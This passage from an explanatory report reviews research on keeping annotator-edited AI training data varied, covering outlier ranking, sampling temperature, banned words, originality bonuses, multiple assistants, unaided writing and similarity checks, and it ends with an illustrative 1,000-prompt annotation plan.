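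Assigning each editor one draft at random avoids this loss of variety. A company could also group the drafts by what they recommend and hand out equal numbers from each group, but it would need to sample enough drafts to find the rare answers. If the model suggests a dog walk 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that none of twenty drafts will suggest it. Editors should still be able to reject a draft, because some answers are rare because they are bad. Editors with conflicting preferences can also keep rare answers in the data if each has enough drafts to choose from.

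Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems*, developed a way to find unusual texts automatically. They were collecting different ways to ask a banking chatbot for the same thing, such as an account balance. Their program converts each sentence to an embedding, averages the embeddings for each kind of request and ranks the sentences by their distance from the average:

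distance of text x = |embedding of x − average embedding|

In Larson and colleagues' method, crowdworkers check sentences that are far from the average, which are either mistakes or rare but correct phrasings. Workers also confirm that a sentence hasn't drifted towards a different request before it is reused. The correct sentences start the next round, in which other workers paraphrase them. Larson and colleagues report that this produced more diverse data and more robust models.

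When the ranking was tested on real crowdsourced sentences using the best embedding method, the fifth of sentences furthest from the average contained more than 80% of the errors. There were only 51 errors, so most of the sentences in that fifth must have been correct. Automatically deleting outliers would therefore remove many good examples along with the bad ones.

The same ranking could be applied to twenty drafts about a barking dog. The furthest draft might suggest the evening walk or be nonsense, and an editor can easily tell which. But embeddings also depend on wording and length, so the furthest draft could just as well be an oddly phrased polite note.

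Matching drafts to each editor's style might also make the drafts differ more. But in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), the share of suggested text that people used rose by 5 percentage points when the suggestions were in their own style.

### Riskier drafts with human correction

At a temperature of 1.3, the earlier shares of 60% for the note, 30% for the chat and 10% for the dog walk would become about 54%, 32% and 14%. The model would also make more mistakes, which people would have to correct.

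Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, tested this trade-off with training data for classifiers. They had GPT-3 write thousands of short texts for each of eight tasks, such as film reviews with a positive or negative label. They tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and they also tried penalising the tokens that GPT-3 had already used most. The penalty changed a token's score, from which the model calculates its probability, by:

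change in score = −7.5 × the token's share of the text so far, in per cent

The change could not go below −7.5. Relative to tokens without a penalty, a token that made up 0.1% of the text became about half as likely, and one that made up 1% or more became about 1,800 times less likely.

Both methods made the texts more diverse but caused more of them to have the wrong label. For example, a review meant to be positive might turn out negative. The penalty did more damage than the higher temperature. Even so, classifiers trained on the more diverse texts were more accurate, and correcting the labels increased the benefit:

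| Labels | Gain in accuracy from using both methods instead of neither |
|---|---|
| As GPT-3 produced them | 9.4 percentage points |
| All corrected | 17.8 percentage points |

Correcting the labels of the most diverse data raised accuracy by 14.4 points. Checking every text may not be necessary. Chung and colleagues also tried correcting only 180 texts per dataset and training simple classifiers to correct the rest, and the final classifiers still beat GPT-3 on average when GPT-3 had only a few examples to learn from. Deleting off-topic texts brought no consistent gain.

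Other models, mostly ones trained on real data, corrected the labels in place of people. Correcting a label is also much easier than correcting a response. Fixing a negative review labelled "positive" takes a one-word change, while fixing a muddled answer about noise law requires an editor to find the error, look up the rule and rewrite the passage. At high enough temperatures, there may be nothing usable to correct, as with most of the code that Qwen wrote at a temperature of 2.

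Penalizing frequent words also does little to vary the ideas, because the model may express the same idea with synonyms. If "polite" and "note" have become too common, for example, it may suggest a courteous letter instead.

### Banned words and unusual examples

A company can restrict people in the same way by listing words to avoid. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) describes a 2020 study led by Larson that did this. In the first round, crowdworkers paraphrased sentences freely. In later rounds, some of them had to avoid words that earlier paraphrases had overused, with three banned words in the second round and six in the third.

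*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) applied the idea to natural language inference, the task in which annotators overused "never". After each round, the researchers banned five to seven more words closely associated with one label. They also gave workers optional challenges that targeted habits a word list can't catch, such as relying on the same kind of reasoning.

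These methods seem to help less when a model does the writing. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) had five language models paraphrase sentences from six datasets, using instructions originally designed for crowdworkers, and then trained classifiers on the results. Banning words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but only by about 2% to 10%, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers didn't reliably improve either.

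Adding examples to the prompt worked better. The examples were earlier paraphrases far from the average, chosen with Larson and colleagues' method. Classifiers trained on the resulting data were more accurate and gave more consistent results, even though the vocabulary was often no richer than before. Choosing between the two methods by counting different words would therefore have led to the less useful one.

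Showing editors unusual examples could make their answers more alike, a risk that this experiment couldn't reveal. Seeing GPT-4's ideas anchored the story writers in Doshi and Hauser's study, and an unusual example could anchor editors too. If every editor sees the evening dog walk as an example of an original answer, it may replace the polite note as the usual answer. The company should therefore use examples from other prompts or give each editor different ones.

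### Paying for difference

Paying per item rewards people for leaving a draft alone, so an obvious remedy is to reward originality. Jo and Raghavan told half of their participants that only the most original submissions would earn the larger bonuses, while the others expected a bonus for good technique or clear information. The researchers eventually paid everyone in each experiment the same bonus.

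In the larger experiment, 400 people wrote short sales pitches for a digital camera. Among those with access to AI, rewarding originality made the pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. With that reward, 67% of the three-word phrases in a typical pitch came from the AI, compared with 87% when the reward was for technical quality. The pitches were still less diverse than those by people who wrote alone.

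Another language model rated the originality groups' pitches slightly lower on technical quality. Lower quality doesn't fully explain their greater diversity, because among pitches with the same quality score, theirs still differed more from one another.

More effort doesn't always produce more variety. In the smaller experiment, participants who expected a reward for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts for the AI, without a matching gain in diversity. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more of its text. That tendency could matter in annotation projects, because many of the workers use AI tools every day.

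Paying for originality could encourage people to write strange responses, for example to a question about a barking dog. To prevent this, a second person could confirm that a response is useful before its originality counts. The company should also exclude questions with one right answer, because an original answer to those is usually wrong.

The closest evidence from training data is Bartolo and colleagues' bonus, but it rewarded difficult questions, not different ones.

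### More than one assistant

A second assistant might offset the influence of the first. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote short essays alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants that had different roles. In an argumentative essay, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The assistants were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people in the one-assistant group used one of them.

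The team extracted the main points of each essay and measured how similar they were across writers:

| Help available | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Essays written with one assistant were significantly more alike than those written alone. Essays written with two assistants were about as alike as those written alone, and their quality improved about as much as with one. But the difference in similarity between one and two assistants wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.065), and all three similarity scores were within 0.013 of each other. People with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

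The experiment can't separate the effect of using two models from the effect of giving them different roles. The participants wrote the essays themselves, and the assistants commented in at most 50 words at a time. Two short comments leave a writer more freedom than two finished drafts would. Kumar and colleagues could use the essays of only 247 of the 419 people they recruited, partly because many accounts on recruitment platforms now seem to be automated.

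### Keeping some writing unaided

The simplest protection is to have people write a fixed share of the responses without a model draft. These responses also give the company its human baseline, and they resemble the fresh data that limited the loss of variety when models were repeatedly retrained.

The barking-dog calculation gives a rough idea of how large the share should be. Suppose editors who start from drafts agree with each other 45% of the time, and any pair that includes an unaided writer agrees 10% of the time. If a share f of the responses is unaided:

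chance that two responses agree = 0.10 + 0.35 × (1 − f)²

Agreement drops from 45% to 32% when a fifth of the responses are written unaided, and to 19% when half are. The first unaided responses help the most because each can differ from all the edited ones.

The main drawback of unaided writing is the time it takes, and the company also has to make sure that people aren't using AI. Li and colleagues blocked pasting, recorded typing and asked people whether they had used AI. They still had to discard 40 of the 467 stories they collected, including later versions built on suspect text. Several participants in different chains had written about a dragon and a world without pain, and the researchers suspected a common outside source.

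People who don't edit model drafts should do the unaided writing, since editors might carry the model's ideas over into it. A model shouldn't polish the responses afterwards either, since that could make them more alike again.

### Checking whole batches

The most useful check is to compare several people's answers to the same prompts. A company can calculate the average similarity between each person's answers and everyone else's, as Jo and Raghavan did, then compare the scores of people who edited drafts with those of people who wrote alone.

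To allow for the overlap between pairs, Jo and Raghavan used a jackknife, which recalculates the average with each person left out in turn. For n people:

variance of the average = (n − 1)/n × sum of (average without person i − mean of these averages)²

If leaving out one editor changes the result a lot, the apparent uniformity may come from that editor alone.

The second check compares how often each phrase occurs in edited and unaided responses:

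overuse = share of edited responses with the phrase ÷ share of unaided responses with the phrase

This needs a large sample of human writing. If people use a phrase in one response out of 500, there is a 61% chance that 250 unaided responses won't contain it at all. A small project could add the human-written answers from No Robots, although the prompts in that dataset would cover different subjects. Comparing thousands of phrases will also turn up some large differences by chance, so the result is best treated as a list for someone to read.

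Many companies could also measure edit distance, which counts the changes between a draft and its edited version. This shows which editors submit drafts almost unchanged, and whether they edit less as a project goes on. But it can rank edits in the wrong order:

| Draft | Edited version | Words changed | New idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave your neighbour a polite note. | Write them something friendly about it. | 6 of 6 | No |
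| You could try leaving a note. | You could try walking the dog. | 3 of 6 | Yes |

Jo and Raghavan found this problem in real stories. Participants' final versions were about as varied in wording as stories people wrote without AI, but their embeddings were still more alike. A company that looked only at the wording would have thought editing had solved the problem.

A minimum edit distance would make a poor target, because editors could meet it by replacing words that were fine. A more informative check would be to have someone summarise the recommendation in a sample of drafts and in their edited versions, then count how often it changed. If the count is low, the variety of ideas depends almost entirely on the drafts. That isn't necessarily bad, since the original advice may have been right.

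### An illustration with 1,000 prompts

The following plan uses invented numbers to show how these methods could fit together. It assumes that editing a draft takes 6 minutes, outlining and then editing takes 10, and writing without a draft takes 15.

| Prompts | Method | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 with one checkable answer | Edit a draft and check the facts | 400 | 40 |
| 456 open-ended | Outline, then edit a draft based on the outline | 456 | 76 |
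| 114 open-ended | Write without a draft | 114 | 28.5 |
| 30 open-ended, for comparison | Five people use each of the three methods on every prompt | 450 | 77.5 |

The total is 222 hours, compared with 100 for editing one draft per prompt. More than a third of the time goes to the 30 comparison prompts, but a company could repeat that part only when it changes the model or the guidelines.

The work would proceed as follows:

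1. Someone sorts the prompts by whether several different answers would be useful. The company then assigns the open-ended prompts to methods at random.
2. Annotators write their outlines before seeing any model text. The company picks one of several models at random to write each draft, sampling at temperature 1.
3. Annotators correct the drafts and can discard any that ignore the outline. A second person checks for accuracy and usefulness.
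4. The company pays by the hour, with a bonus for useful recommendations that few other people gave. It works out the bonus from the comparison prompts, where it can see what others wrote.
5. Nobody answers the same comparison prompt twice. People who write without drafts don't edit drafts during the project.
6. The company starts with the comparison prompts and measures similarity in wording, style and recommendations.

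If outlined responses turn out nearly as varied as unaided ones, the company can continue with the plan. If they are about as uniform as ordinary edited drafts, the extra four minutes per response are wasted, and the company should move people to unaided writing. If even the unaided responses are uniform, the guidelines may be too strict, or the question may have fewer good answers than expected.

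All 450 comparison responses could go into the training data if they are good enough. They would show the model several acceptable answers to the same question, which a dataset with one response per prompt can't do.

The evidence for each part of the plan, and for the alternatives, comes from different kinds of text:

| Way of working | Tested on | Did anyone train a model on the result? |
|---|---|---|
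| Outlining first | Stories, by Li and colleagues | No |
| Drafts from several models or personas | Stories and product ideas, mostly without editors | No |
| Two assistants | Essays, by Kumar and colleagues | No |
| Rewarding originality | Stories and sales pitches, by Jo and Raghavan | No |
| High temperature and token penalties, with corrections | Labelled texts, by Chung and colleagues | Yes, classifiers |
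| Unusual examples | Paraphrases, by Larson and colleagues and by Cegin and colleagues | Yes, mainly classifiers |
| Banned words | Paraphrases and inference examples | Yes, classifiers, with mixed results |
| Adding fresh real data | Logic expressions and images | Yes, small language models and image generators |

The methods tested on training data mostly vary the wording, which is what a classifier needs. A banking chatbot, for example, has to recognise fifty ways of asking for an account balance as the same request. But an assistant answering the question about the dog needs examples that differ in what they recommend. The methods that seem most likely to provide them, such as outlining first, have so far been used only to write stories and essays.
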